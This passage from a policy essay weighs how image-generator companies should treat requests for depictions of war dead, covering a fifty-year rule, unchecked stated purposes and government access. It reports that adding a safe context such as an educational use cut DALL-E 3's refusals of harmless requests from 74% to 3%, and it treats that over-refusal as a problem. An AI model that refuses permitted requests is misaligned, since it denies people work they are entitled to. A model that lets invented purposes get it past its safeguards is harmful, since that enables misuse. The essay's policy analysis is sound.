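A company can also refuse to make something because making it is wrong, even if others would make it. A printer who refuses to print forged death notices doesn't need to show that no other printer would print them. This argument is strongest for request E, where the company would itself be degrading a real person.

### Purposes that nobody can check

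If image generators granted requests because of a stated purpose, people would mostly learn which purpose to type. The rewriting experiment gives some idea of how sensitive filters have been to wording. The language model reworded harmless requests, sometimes by adding a safe context such as an educational or scientific use. In the illegal activities category, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused 74% of harmless requests before rewriting and 3% after. Other changes in wording contributed to the drop, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test rewritten harmful requests, so the result doesn't prove that people who lie about their purpose would succeed as often.

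Under the rule above, the company doesn't need to know whether a user is honest, because the pictures it offers are useful to honest people and much less useful to liars. A drawing of dead civilians can serve a lesson, a protest or a storyboard, but nobody can pass it off as a photograph from the scene. Some work, such as research on detection, requires photorealistic images. For that, the company can check the person once, when it opens their account, instead of judging their explanation for every request.

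### Companies deciding which wars people see

A few companies would decide what millions of users can depict, and those companies have their own commercial and political interests. The refusals apply only to invented pictures, so photographs of a war remain as available as before. But a company could easily make its generator refuse unevenly, as the Russian generator Kandinsky did with requests about Ukraine.

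The rule limits this power because it doesn't depend on who killed whom, or on whether the killing happened. A company that allowed images of "true" atrocities and refused images of false ones would have to judge disputed events within hours, often under pressure from governments. A fixed period of fifty years leaves less room for favouritism than a list of sensitive conflicts, which someone would have to update and allies of one side would try to influence.

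Under human rights law, a rule on expression must be clear enough for people to follow and must not give unlimited discretion to those who enforce it. This principle, which the Oversight Board applies, binds only states, but companies can adopt it, as Meta has promised to do. Partnership on AI also asks developers of generators to publish a policy on how people may use them. For war-death images, a company should publish the steps, a set of worked examples and the results of tests in which only the city or the nationality of the dead changes. It should also let users appeal, and let outsiders run the same tests without risking their accounts.

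Limits should apply to governments too, since they make some of the fakes. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues want states to agree on norms against using synthetic media in psychological operations that spread disinformation during armed conflict. Until such norms exist, a company shouldn't give an army, an embassy or a state broadcaster the vetted access to photorealistic images of war dead that it gives researchers. Military medical schools can use images of wounds on plain backgrounds, as anyone can.

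The exception for the Holocaust requires a company to single out one event, and other communities will ask, some with good reason, why it has not protected the memory of their dead in the same way. The company could publish a test for exceptions, such as evidence that organised deniers or content farms are already exploiting invented pictures of an event, and add other events that meet it. Judging which events meet the test would bring back some of the discretion that the fifty-year limit was supposed to remove.
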